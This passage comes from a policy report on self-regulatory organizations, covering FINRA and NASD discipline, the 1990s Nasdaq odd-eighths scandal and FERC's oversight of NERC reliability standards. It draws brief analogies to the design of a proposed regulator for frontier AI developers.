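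The hearing panel called this conversion, which means deliberately taking property without any right to it. Under FINRA's guidelines, a bar is "standard" for conversion, whatever the amount. The NAC changed the label to misappropriation. The guidelines had no entry for that, so the NAC used the one for conversion and kept the bar. The SEC agreed with the NAC in May 2010.

By the time he reached the D.C. Circuit, Saad admitted that he had broken the rules and argued only that a lifetime bar was too harsh. The litigation that followed therefore concerned only the last of the section 19(e) questions.

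### The first remand

The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in June 2013 because the SEC had mentioned two of Saad's arguments without addressing them (opinion by Judge Edwards, reproduced in FindLaw's *John M.E. Saad v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Saad had argued that Penn Mutual fired him before any regulator knew what he had done, and FINRA's guidelines list discipline by an employer at that stage as a possible reason for leniency. He had also pointed to the stress he was under at work and at home.

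The SEC's lawyers replied that the agency had implicitly rejected the arguments by stating in its opinion that it rejected any that were inconsistent with the views expressed there. Edwards did not accept such a blanket statement in a case about a lifetime bar, which the court had earlier compared to capital punishment. He required the SEC to consider each mitigating factor that the record supported. He took no position on whether Saad should return to the industry.

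Although Edwards had left the question to the SEC, the SEC passed it to the NAC with a list of points to address. Almost two years passed before Saad could appeal the NAC's new decision, which again imposed a bar. The NAC accepted that his stress was significant but found no evidence that it had interfered with his ability to follow the rules. It gave him no credit for losing his job, partly because being fired does not stop anyone from working elsewhere.

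The SEC disagreed with the NAC about the firing. Its opinion, *In the Matter of the Application of John M.E. Saad* (2015), said that dismissal before regulators detect the misconduct should count in a person's favor. But Saad had kept lying for months after he lost his job, so the dismissal had not changed his behavior. The SEC also believed him about the stress, but it thought that while stress might explain a thoughtless act that someone later puts right, it didn't explain researching hotel prices and forging receipts. It upheld the bar a second time.

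The D.C. Circuit accepted this analysis in *John M.E. Saad v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2017). The remand did not help Saad, but it made the SEC explain how FINRA's guideline on employer discipline applies to a firing. Another broker whose employer disciplines them first, and who then tells investigators the truth, would have a stronger case for a lighter sanction.

### Is a lifetime bar a punishment?

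The same 2017 ruling also sent back to the SEC the question of whether a FINRA bar is a penalty. Under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, the SEC may uphold an expulsion to protect investors but not to punish. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had held in *Kokesh v. SEC* that disgorgement, an order to hand over the profits of wrongdoing, is a "penalty" for the purposes of a five-year time limit, partly because it is meant to deter. Saad argued that FINRA bars are also meant to deter, so they must be penalties too, and FINRA could not impose them.

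Two of the three judges wrote separately about this. Judge Kavanaugh, who has since joined the Supreme Court, thought *Kokesh* had overturned the older cases. He reasoned that an expulsion does nothing to compensate a victim, so it makes little sense to call it a remedy. Judge Millett doubted that *Kokesh* applied, because it involved a different sanction under a different statute and had nothing to do with enforcing an industry's professional standards.

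The SEC took 16 months after the last brief to answer. *In the Matter of the Application of John M.E. Saad* (2019) pointed out that Congress requires FINRA to have rules under which it can bar people. It also pointed out that Congress told the SEC to check whether each sanction is excessive, which would be pointless if every bar were excessive by definition. The SEC added that nearly all sanctions deter someone, so Saad's argument would make nearly all of them punishments. It accepted that a bar could still be punitive if FINRA imposed it only because of past misconduct, with no regard for the public interest.

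The D.C. Circuit ended the case in November 2020 with *John Saad v. SEC*. Judge Tatel read *Kokesh* as ruling on a time limit and leaving the circuit's precedents on bars in place. Saad had warned that FINRA and the SEC could escape serious scrutiny just by calling a sanction remedial. Tatel disagreed, pointing out that the court had remanded the case in 2013 because it would not accept the bar until the SEC explained it.

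Review lasted thirteen years from the complaint, and none of the three tiers above the hearing panel changed the sanction. The D.C. Circuit accounted for about 75 of the 158 months. The SEC's first review took eight months and its second took six from the date of Saad's appeal, so fresh review of the record was fairly quick, but sending the case back and forth took much longer. An AI developer would find delays of this length hard to tolerate, and so would the public if a dangerous model stayed in use throughout. The facts of Saad's case would not change during review, whereas a ruling on an AI model's risks would be of little use thirteen years later.

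### How often FINRA loses, and how long appeals take

Few disciplinary cases reach the SEC. It expects about 25 applications a year for review of SRO discipline, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Wants Tips to Simplify Broker Discipline Challenges* (2025). That figure covers the stock exchanges as well as FINRA. FINRA alone barred or suspended more than 400 people in 2025. In the Newport case, FINRA charged the firm and seven individuals. Two of the individuals settled and three defaulted. The firm and the other two individuals went through the hearing and the NAC, and only the firm appealed to the SEC.

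No reliable overall figure exists for how often the SEC reduces or cancels FINRA's sanctions, but reversals appear to be uncommon. ThinkAdvisor's *In Rare Move, SEC Overturns a FINRA Bar Over Test Taking* (2025) reports on Thomas Lykos, whom FINRA barred in December 2021 for getting help on a qualification exam. Three years and seven months later, in July 2025, the SEC upheld some of FINRA's findings, set others aside and replaced the bar with a suspension that ended immediately.

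FINRA has also lost bigger cases. It fined Scottsdale Capital Advisors $1.5 million over sales of unregistered shares in very small companies and barred one of the firm's officers for life. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Vacates $1.6 Million In FINRA Fines Against Broker-Dealer And Officers* explains that the SEC overturned the sanctions because the NAC had applied the wrong legal standards and had not adequately explained its conclusions. The inadequate explanation resembles the fault the D.C. Circuit found in the SEC's own first decision on Saad.

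Penalties change more often inside FINRA. ThinkAdvisor's *It Pays to Fight Back Against SEC, FINRA* (2014) describes the law firm Sutherland's survey of 2013 cases. FINRA's hearing panels found that the staff had failed to prove 16% of their charges. The panels gave 53% of respondents a lower monetary sanction than the staff wanted and 29% a higher one. The survey is old, and its percentages would fit a sample of only 17 respondents, so it is weak evidence about FINRA today. But it suggests that the panels did not simply approve what the staff asked for.

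The time the SEC takes varies widely. Newport waited 22 months from its appeal to the SEC's decision. Appeals from the SEC's own administrative law judges are a separate category. In the six months to March 2026, the SEC reported disposing of only two of these, a median of 452 days after briefing ended. Bloomberg Law's *Lek Securities Challenges Half-Million NYSE Fine, SEC Review* (2025) describes a brokerage, Lek, that was contesting penalties from 2012, including a $575,000 fine. Lek told the D.C. Circuit that the SEC had spent a decade reviewing them.

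A remand to FINRA can also leave someone without access to a court. FINRA began a case against Frank Black and his firm, Southeast Investments, in September 2015, and the SEC later returned it to FINRA for more work. Black tried to go directly to a court of appeals, but in *Frank Black v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Fourth Circuit described the case as still ongoing and told him to wait for a final SEC order. The NAC issued its new decision in June 2025, according to the SEC (2026), nearly ten years after the case began.

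### Gregory Acosta's exclusion

In June 2020 the SEC set aside a FINRA decision that had never gone before a hearing panel. BrokeAndBroker's *Gregory Acosta Hands FINRA an Earth Shattering, Precedent Setting, Historic, Stunning Defeat* (2020), by the securities lawyer Bill Singer, quotes the SEC's opinion at length.

California's insurance department had accused Acosta, a broker who also sold insurance, of secretly making his own company the beneficiary of a $750,000 policy on an elderly customer's life. Acosta denied any fraud, and the customer's family, lawyer and accountant supported him. He settled in May 2018 without admitting or denying the allegations and accepted restricted insurance licenses in place of his full ones.

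Under the Securities Exchange Act, a final state order based on a violation of an anti-fraud law disqualifies a person from working for a FINRA firm. That July, a FINRA analyst wrote to Acosta's employer, Kestra, that the California order disqualified him. Kestra could either ask FINRA for permission to keep him or end its association with him, and it let him go.

FINRA argued that the SEC had no jurisdiction because FINRA had not yet refused anyone permission to employ Acosta. But only a firm could ask for that permission, and FINRA conceded that individuals had no similar process. A broker whose employer declined to ask would never have had a decision to appeal. The SEC held that the letter in effect barred Acosta and that the SEC could review it.

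The SEC then read the settlement for itself. California had alleged several violations, only some of which involved fraud, and neither the settlement nor the order identified fraud as the basis for the discipline. The only provision Acosta had expressly agreed to comply with did not concern fraud. FINRA argued that the order must rest on fraud because nothing in it excluded fraud. The SEC rejected this argument and set the disqualification aside, almost two years after the letter.

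Singer called the decision a landmark. That may be true of the ruling on jurisdiction, which allowed appeals by people who previously had no right to one. The ruling on the settlement was more ordinary, because it didn't require judging anyone's credibility and the SEC could interpret a short legal document at least as well as a FINRA analyst could.

### Fresh review of someone else's record

In the Acosta and Saad cases, the important facts were documented or undisputed. The SEC relies on FINRA much more when the outcome depends on what investigators looked for and whom they questioned.

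FINRA's staff choose the charges. Under Section 19(e), the SEC reviews the conduct that the SRO found and the rules that it cited, so on appeal the SEC tests FINRA's charges but does not look for better ones. The staff also decide what evidence to demand. Erenstein lost his case because he had refused to say whether he had declared $10,000 from a client as income. The SEC held that the staff determine which records are relevant and need not explain why. FINRA also influences the penalty, because the SEC uses FINRA's guidelines as a benchmark even though it says they do not bind it. In Saad's case, the starting point was a bar because FINRA's guidelines listed it as the standard penalty.

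Independent review corrects some of FINRA's mistakes. In Erenstein's case, the Eleventh Circuit held that the SEC's independent review of the record cured any error the panel had made by issuing its decision late. But the SEC can't make up for evidence that nobody collected. Suppose a private AI regulator fined a developer for underestimating what a model could do in a cyberattack, and the developer appealed to a federal agency. The agency could reweigh every test result in the file without deferring to the regulator. But if neither the regulator nor the developer had tested the model with the tools that real attackers use, the agency's independent judgment would rest on the same incomplete evidence. To do better, it would need access to the model and people able to test it.

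Appeals also come almost entirely from people who think FINRA was too harsh. A customer who thinks FINRA should have charged a broker has no sanction to appeal, and section 19(d) does not require FINRA to notify the SEC when it closes an investigation without charges. The SEC has to learn about those cases in other ways, such as inspecting FINRA or conducting its own investigation of the broker.

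## When the private regulator fails: the Nasdaq dealers and the NASD

The SEC's reviews under sections 19(b) and 19(e) begin when an SRO files a rule or punishes someone. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market followed a custom that kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide. The custom was not a rule of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, so the SEC had no filing to review. The NASD did not investigate the custom, so nobody had a penalty to appeal.

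The NASD owned Nasdaq and was also its main regulator. Nasdaq's dealers, called market makers, each posted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the highest price at which any dealer would buy and the lowest price at which any dealer would sell is called the inside spread, and it is a cost to investors. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 if the inside spread was a quarter of a dollar, but $125 if it was an eighth, the usual minimum step between prices at the time.

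### The missing odd eighths

Prices quoted in eighths of a dollar can fall on an even eighth, such as $20¼, or an odd one, such as $20⅛. Dealers who set their prices independently can be expected to use both. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them, including Apple and Lotus. The inside spread in those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents.

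This was strange because a dealer who offered a slightly better price than everyone else would normally expect to win business. Christie and Schultz tested several innocent explanations, including trading volume and an earlier theory that traders round their prices to make bargaining easier, but none accounted for the pattern. They could not rule out the remaining possibility, tacit collusion, in which each dealer keeps to quarters because the others do, without an explicit agreement. They did not prove that it had occurred.

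Newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft then moved to odd eighths in unison. They also found that average spreads in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco fell by nearly 50% on May 27, and that Apple's followed on the next trading day. Dealers' costs don't halve overnight, so the old spreads probably did not reflect cost alone. The publicity may not have been the only cause of the drop, because on May 24, at a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns, a senior NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads.

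Some economists offered explanations other than collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) pointed to preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a favored dealer who matches the best price on the market without having to post it. A dealer with a guaranteed flow of orders gains little by posting a better price. *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) presented a model in which competition between dealers does not necessarily push spreads down to cost, and avoiding odd prices helps dealers coordinate. Both mechanisms could have been at work, and no one could tell from price data alone how the dealers had come to behave alike.

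The SEC could demand other evidence. It opened a formal inquiry in the fall of 1994, and Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) credit publicity about the study with launching both that inquiry and a Justice Department investigation. SEC staff took testimony from traders and reviewed thousands of hours of recorded phone calls. The SEC (1996) described a convention that senior traders taught to junior ones. A dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in quarters. More than 80% of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's National Market followed this pattern before May 1994. Even the dealers who narrowed their spreads that month generally kept to the convention, cutting their own spreads below 75 cents before quoting in anything but quarters.

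Traders who broke the convention received harassing phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. Preference trading alone does not easily explain these calls, because dealers with no reason to offer better prices would not need colleagues to stop them. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a trading system whose prices the general public could not see. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. But the SEC concluded that the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had formally agreed to it.

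### What the NASD already knew

The NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the convention in June 1990, before Christie and Schultz noticed the pattern. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff were present. One member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that narrowing a spread would prompt phone calls. The committee decided it was an "internal" matter for a traders' association to handle.

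Two years later, in a memo that went to the NASD's top management, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. *Forbes* reported the phone calls in August 1993, and the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true." The NASD still did not investigate. It issued public denials after the Christie and Schultz study appeared, and undertook research to discredit the findings. One of its contracts with an outside economist allowed it to block publication for $1,000, because poor results might bring bad publicity.

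Two outside researchers using public price data did more to expose the problem than either the NASD or the SEC. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing such conduct. Its own 1963 study had already found that dealers in these markets sometimes only appeared to compete.

Outsiders would have a harder time doing the same for frontier AI. They can test a model once a company releases it, but the results behind a risk determination about an unreleased model usually stay inside the company. An SRO that ignored a weak determination might be the only body outside the company that knew about it.

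### The dealers' influence over enforcement

NASD staff could not bring a disciplinary case without approval from a district committee of industry members, which acted like a grand jury. The same committees then judged the cases they had approved, and they also decided who could join the NASD. The New York committee consisted largely of people from market-making firms.

The effect was clearest in the NASD's choice of targets. Its firm quote rule required dealers to trade at the prices they posted. The SEC counted the formal actions that the NASD brought under this rule against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms. There were two in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994. The NASD brought thirteen in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

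The NASD was much stricter with firms that traded heavily through its Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the dealers' posted prices. The dealers disliked these firms. The NASD listed a special telephone number for SOES violations, carried out "sweep" examinations and delayed or restricted the membership of firms likely to use the system. In 1994 SOES firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honor their prices. An NASD committee ruled out discipline for most of these complaints, using criteria that conflicted with the SEC's rule and the NASD's own.

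Appeals to the SEC would not have corrected this imbalance. A SOES firm that the NASD punished could ask the SEC to decide for itself whether the firm had broken the rules, but the firm might well have broken them. The SEC took no position on the individual cases. Every sanction could have been correct while the NASD's enforcement as a whole was biased. A reviewer could see the bias only by comparing the cases the NASD brought with the ones it declined to bring.

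Reviewing rules one at a time had a similar weakness. The SEC temporarily approved changes that limited access to SOES, and later found that ideas for such changes often came from trade associations that market makers controlled. The NASD also had an "excess spread" rule, which capped each dealer's spread at 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads. A dealer who narrowed a spread could therefore force rivals to narrow theirs, which gave the rivals another reason to object, even though the rule looked like a protection for investors. The SEC eventually made the NASD agree to fix or repeal the rule.

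### Supervising the SRO itself

Section 19(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires an SRO to obey the Act and its own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse. An SRO can therefore break the law by failing to enforce them, so the SEC can act even when there is no new rule or penalty to review.

Section 19(h) lets the SEC sanction an SRO by censuring it, limiting its activities, or suspending or revoking its registration. After a hearing, the SEC can also censure or remove an officer or director who willfully broke the law, willfully abused their authority or, without a reasonable excuse, failed to enforce the rules. Before 1975, the SEC could do little except end an SRO's registration or write new rules, and it rarely acted. Ending the registration of an SRO as large as the NASD would have been hard, since someone would still have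 had to regulate thousands of firms. The newer powers allowed smaller sanctions, but the SEC used them sparingly. It listed only four earlier enforcement actions against SROs, all between 1980 and 1992.

The SEC announced its settlement with the NASD on August 8, 1996. It found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal securities law, and censured it. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but committed $100 million over five years to better market surveillance and more staff for examinations, enforcement and internal audit. Unlike a fine, this money stayed within the NASD and paid for work it should already have been doing. The SEC did not mention removing any officers in its account of the NASD's commitments.

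The NASD also moved regulation into one subsidiary, NASD Regulation, and the stock market into another. Each subsidiary's board was split equally between industry and non-industry members, and non-industry members became a majority on the parent's board. Much of this design came from a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, which the NASD had appointed in November 1994 and which reported before the SEC finished its investigation. The settlement also ended the power of NASD committees to veto cases and required professional hearing officers to preside over disciplinary hearings. The NASD promised to build an audit trail that would record each order from receipt to execution, so that its staff could reconstruct what dealers had done.

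The SEC routinely uses inspections to find such problems earlier. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight* reported that an early review found "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay. The latest review, GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), counted 21 program inspections that the SEC began in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They covered eight of the ten areas that Congress listed, including conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance. The SEC had covered the other two, former FINRA employees and members' advertising, in separate work.

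Full coverage improves on the early review, but it does not show that the SEC would catch another failure like the NASD's. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) found that 69 earlier SEC reviews had typically focused on FINRA's policies and procedures, including whether FINRA carried them out. The NASD had rules against many of the dealers' abuses but seldom enforced them. The public also can't judge how serious the SEC's findings were, because GAO had to omit their number and type from the published version as confidential. At a House hearing in March 2026, witnesses generally agreed that the SEC should supervise FINRA more closely, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). One investor advocate called FINRA's current overhaul of its rules a path toward "appeasement" of the industry.

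### Capture and repair

The NASD's own files contain evidence for most of the case against self-regulation. Its managers had a written account of the problem in 1992, and the organization defended its members when the problem became public. Steele (2026) draws a general lesson from financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but argues that it could never be all of it, and he worries about a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

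Defenders can reply that supervision worked, though late. Just over two years after the newspaper reports, the SEC had forced the NASD to reorganize, and it survived in a better form. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an AI regulator under federal supervision, and the settlement is evidence that a supervising agency can reform an SRO without abolishing it.

The SEC also helped fix Nasdaq directly by writing its own order-handling rules, which took effect in stages from January 1997. Simaan and colleagues explain that the most significant change brought the better prices that dealers had been posting on private systems such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public quotes. This made it harder for dealers to offer one price to each other and a worse one to the public. Even Frazier thinks some of the shift in power from SROs to the SEC was justified. An agency limited to reviewing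 a private regulator's decisions, as one overseeing an AI regulator might be, would have had a much harder time fixing Nasdaq because it could not have demanded evidence or written rules itself.

FINRA is now trying to undo part of the 1996 settlement. On November 2, 2026, it asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when the NASD divested Nasdaq in 2006, and that its professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The divestiture removed one reason to protect the market's reputation, but the dealers' power to veto cases came from their seats on NASD committees. FINRA's second argument addresses that problem more directly, and its audit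 committee would keep a public majority. The SEC has to rule on the new board under section 19(b), and on a separate request to release FINRA from the 1996 commitment.

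## How FERC reviews grid reliability standards: the disputes of 2007 to 2010

Unlike the SEC, FERC must give "due weight" to an SRO's technical expertise when it reviews a proposed rule. Congress never defined the phrase. FERC, NERC and the electricity industry argued about what it meant from 2007 to 2010, while NERC's drafting teams struggled to make the hundreds of changes FERC had ordered.

### What FERC may do with a standard

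A reliability standard has no force until FERC approves it, so delay at FERC keeps a new standard from taking effect, whereas delay at the SEC can let a rule through. First and Faugust set out the powers that section 215(d) of the Federal Power Act gives the agency:

- FERC may approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest".
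- If it disapproves of a standard "in whole or in part", it must remand the standard to NERC.
- On its own initiative or after a complaint, it may order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that addresses "a specific matter".

FERC cannot write a standard itself, although the SEC can amend FINRA's rules. It also cannot approve part of a proposal and reject the rest. In 2020, NERC proposed deleting two requirements from one standard. FERC agreed with only one deletion, so it had to send the whole standard back.

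FERC must give due weight to NERC on the technical content of a standard, but it "shall not defer" to NERC about the standard's effect on competition. The exception is sensible because some of the power companies that vote on standards compete with one another. Section 215 also rules out any standard requiring a company to build new power lines or power plants.

Congress considered giving FERC more control over reliability standards than it eventually did. John Moot's *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?* (2010) recounts the Senate's 2002 debate. Senator Tom Daschle wanted FERC to have final responsibility for setting standards. Senator Craig Thomas wanted an industry-based organization to write them, because the work was highly technical and because Canada and Mexico, which share the grid, would not accept rules from an American agency. The Senate chose Thomas's version, and almost the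 same language became law in 2005. Moot had worked on both sides of the dispute, first as FERC's general counsel when it issued some of its early reliability orders and later as a lawyer for electric utilities.

### No presumption for an approved process

In Order No. 672, issued in February 2006, FERC explained how it would use these powers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that certifies procedures for writing technical standards, had accredited NERC's drafting process. Some in the industry wanted FERC to presume that any standard from such a process was acceptable unless someone showed otherwise. FERC refused, and held that due weight did not create a presumption either and that NERC had to justify each standard on its merits.

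FERC also warned NERC not to submit a "lowest common denominator" standard, meaning a compromise based on the least effective practice in North America. The companies that vote on a draft must later obey it, so they have a reason to prefer a weak one. NERC could consider the cost of compliance, but could not use it to justify lowering every standard to what the least careful company already did.

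This test still set a minimum, much like the SEC's test of consistency with the Securities Exchange Act. A reliability standard had to be technically sound, achieve its goal effectively and efficiently, and make clear who had to do what, but it didn't have to use the best possible method. Eleven years before the D.C. Circuit's OCC ruling, FERC refused to accept an SRO's ordinary procedures as a substitute for justifying what it proposed.

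### Order No. 693 and the trees

NERC filed its first 107 standards in April 2006. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), usually called Order No. 693, approved 83 of them, remanded none, and left 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. But FERC ordered NERC to improve 56 of the 83 approved standards, and First and Faugust count more than 330 directives in the order.

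Xcel Energy, a utility, doubted that FERC could approve a standard and order changes to it at the same time, since the statute requires a remand if FERC disapproves of any part. FERC replied that it was taking two separate actions, each of which the statute allowed. This approach let the 83 standards take effect in June 2007 while NERC worked on the improvements. If FERC had remanded the 56 standards it wanted changed, the grid would have had no enforceable rules on those subjects in the meantime.

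NERC hardly resisted. It had already acknowledged that its standards needed significant improvement, and it mainly asked FERC to describe each problem and leave the wording to NERC. FERC largely agreed, and let NERC answer a directive with a different solution if NERC showed that it would address FERC's concern as efficiently and effectively. According to Moot, neither NERC nor any major company asked FERC to reconsider the order.

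Moot's main example of deference in this period is NERC's standard on trees. Trees touching power lines had helped cause the 2003 blackout. The standard covered lines of 200 kilovolts and above, plus any lower-voltage lines that regional bodies designated as critical. Each owner would set its own clearances between wires and vegetation, but they could not be smaller than the distances in a guide published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

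FERC's staff thought NERC's approach was too lax and suggested a different one. NERC objected that the staff's version would impose an "exorbitant and unnecessary burden" and described the technical work behind its own. In October 2006, FERC proposed to accept NERC's approach, citing due weight as a reason.

The final order was less deferential to NERC than Moot's account suggests. FERC made the clearance requirement enforceable as NERC had written it, but declined to endorse the IEEE distances as the only minimum, because the IEEE had written its guide for highly trained crews who work on live wires with special tools in good weather. For lines of about 120 kilovolts, the guide allowed a gap of 2.45 feet, while a safety standard for tree workers required 12 feet 4 inches at a similar voltage. FERC therefore told NERC to develop a standard that defined the clearance needed to prevent sustained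 outages.

The industry also persuaded FERC to soften two of its own proposals. One was a minimum inspection cycle for vegetation. Progress Energy, another utility, argued that a single minimum for the whole continent would require needless inspections in dry regions and might encourage owners in wet, forested ones to inspect too rarely. FERC dropped the minimum and asked NERC for audit procedures in which experts would judge each owner's cycle against local conditions.

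FERC had also proposed to extend the standard to more lines below 200 kilovolts. It left the details to NERC but insisted that the revised standard cover more lines, because the regional bodies had not designated any operationally significant lines.

First and Faugust report that trees have not caused a cascading blackout since then. The worst tree-related outage, in 2007, cut power to about 40,000 customers. They acknowledge that luck may partly explain this record.

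### The industry votes down a directive

FERC's directives accumulated faster than NERC could answer them. In 2008 FERC approved the first cybersecurity standards and ordered another 106 changes. NERC had estimated in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. Utilities complained that work on drafting teams took their experts away from their ordinary jobs for too long. After three years, FERC calculated that NERC had responded to only about 15% of the directives in Order No. 693. NERC counted differently and said it had dealt with about 175 of some 550.

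FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010) describes open opposition to a directive on FAC-008, a standard on how much electricity each piece of grid equipment can safely carry. That limit depends on the weakest component. In Order No. 693, FERC had required owners to identify that component and, for critical facilities, to calculate how much the limit would rise without it. For example, if a switch limited a critical line to 500 megawatts and the next-weakest component could carry 650, the owner would have to report both the switch and the extra 150 megawatts.

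Several companies argued that information about which component limits a transmission line's capacity would help people trade electricity but do little for reliability. FERC replied that grid operators make better decisions when they have this information, and that nobody would have to buy new equipment. No one asked for a rehearing, so FERC's directive became final.

NERC's drafting team included the requirement in a revised standard. In November 2008, the draft won 70.01% of the weighted vote, just above the two-thirds it needed. But NERC's rules called for a second ballot because some no voters had submitted comments, which repeated the objection that the requirement was a business matter. The drafting team answered that the time for challenging the directive had passed, and that it had to comply unless the directive would harm reliability. In the second ballot, in December, support fell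 to 57.37% and the draft failed. NERC started again without the disputed requirement.

About 43% of the vote had thus stopped NERC from carrying out a final order from FERC, its supervising agency. When FERC certified NERC in 2006, it had worried that a small part of the industry could veto improvements. NERC defended its voting rule by pointing to the industry's record of adopting standards that not everyone liked, and FERC let the rule stand.

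### The orders of March and September 2010

On March 18, 2010, FERC issued nine orders on reliability. It told NERC to change its procedures so that a ballot could no longer block a directive, and it set deadlines for two overdue standards. It also proposed to remand other standards, including one on power reserves in the western states, and to replace NERC's interpretation of a planning standard with its own. Moot points out that FERC did not mention due weight when it proposed to replace the interpretation. He thought the orders could be read as a vote of no confidence in NERC. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, said they suggested that FERC did not consider NERC a strong organization.

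NERC and several trade associations asked FERC to reconsider. They believed FERC was claiming the power to dictate the text of standards, which Congress had declined to give it in 2005. The Canadian Electricity Association added that Canadian regulators trusted NERC's standards because no single government could rewrite them.

FERC denied the requests on September 16 but conceded the main legal point, that it lacked authority to prescribe the specific content of a standard. It said it had already acknowledged this in March. A company that disagreed with a directive could comment on the proposal, ask for a rehearing and then go to court. Once those opportunities had passed, NERC had to submit something that addressed FERC's concern, though it could choose how to do so. If NERC thought FERC's suggested solution was dangerous, it should propose a safer one.

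Two Georgia power companies had argued that NERC needed only to consider a directive. They quoted a sentence from Order No. 693 in which FERC required only that certain comments "receive consideration". FERC pointed out that the companies had inserted words to make the comments sound like FERC's own, when the sentence referred to suggestions from the public.

FERC still did not define due weight, but it said that to receive it, NERC must explain a standard's technical basis and its benefits for reliability. Without that explanation, there would be "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to". FERC also said that each of its own directives should have a clear technical rationale.

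This condition weakens the argument that an agency should defer to AI developers because of their tacit knowledge, which Thomas emphasizes. Under FERC's reading of due weight, the agency would not defer to such knowledge until the developers wrote it down and supported it.

FERC also refused to withdraw the FAC-008 directive. NERC had accepted that the information would be useful to the market but argued that reliability standards, which carry large penalties, were the wrong way to obtain it. FERC answered that a requirement can serve both the market and reliability. NERC had still not complied three and a half years after FERC issued the directive.

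### Western power reserves

A month later, FERC carried out its threat to remand the western standard. Power companies keep spare capacity, called contingency reserve, in case a large power plant or line fails. Once they have used it, they need to restore it before something else fails. The national standard gave them 90 minutes to do this, after the 15 minutes allowed for recovering from the first failure. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional body for 14 western states and parts of Canada and Mexico, had a stricter limit of 60 minutes. It wanted to replace this with the national limit in a new standard, BAL-002-WECC-1.

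WECC had a strong claim to deference. Because WECC covered an entire interconnected grid, the statute required FERC to give due weight to WECC's expertise as well as NERC's. NERC had to presume that WECC's proposal was acceptable, and it endorsed the proposal. WECC argued that it needed no further studies because it was asking only for the limit that applied in the rest of the country.

FERC's *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Resource and Demand Balancing* (2010) rejected the change largely because of WECC's own data. Six times in 15 years, a second loss of more than 1,000 megawatts had occurred 60 to 90 minutes after the first. WECC considered this rate, 0.4 a year, too low to matter, but FERC described it as a potential major disturbance every two to three years. WECC also argued that the western grid would not normally become unstable without a third large failure, but it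 submitted no historical evidence for this.

The national limit suited the western grid poorly because of the grid's physics. Elsewhere, heat is more often the main constraint on a power line. A line takes time to overheat, so operators can briefly exceed its normal limit. Many western lines have a stability limit instead, and exceeding it even briefly can start a cascade of failures. After losing a power plant, a western company may import electricity over such lines until it has replaced the lost supply, so a longer restoration period could keep the lines under stress for longer.

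Three years earlier, WECC had told FERC that its stricter rules were critical to reliability in the West. It now complained that FERC was creating a "one-way ratchet", under which a region could tighten its standards but never relax them. FERC denied this and said it would approve a weaker requirement if WECC showed that the grid would remain reliable. If an AI developer's reviewer followed FERC's approach, a developer that wanted to drop a safeguard it had once called essential would have to show that its system would remain safe without it.

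WECC could fairly reply that the existing standard had never been put to such a test. The standard's reserve levels came from negotiations in the 1960s and were based on engineering judgment, not technical studies. WECC also warned that the old standard set the size of reserves without accounting for wind and solar power. FERC acknowledged the growth of renewable power but thought the old standard would work until WECC could improve it.

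FERC maintained that it had given due weight to WECC's expertise but found the support for the change inadequate. It did not build its own model of the western grid or show that 90 minutes was unsafe. WECC had to show that the change was safe, and it had not, so the old rule stayed in force. The SEC rejected OCC's capital plan in 2019 for much the same reason. FERC ruled 19 months after NERC filed the standard and refused to set an expedited schedule for a replacement.

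### Moot's case for more deference

Moot proposed a simpler rule, under which FERC would approve any standard for which NERC gave a rational explanation, even if FERC would have chosen differently after a fresh review. He took the test from *State Farm*, a leading 1983 Supreme Court case on arbitrary-and-capricious review.

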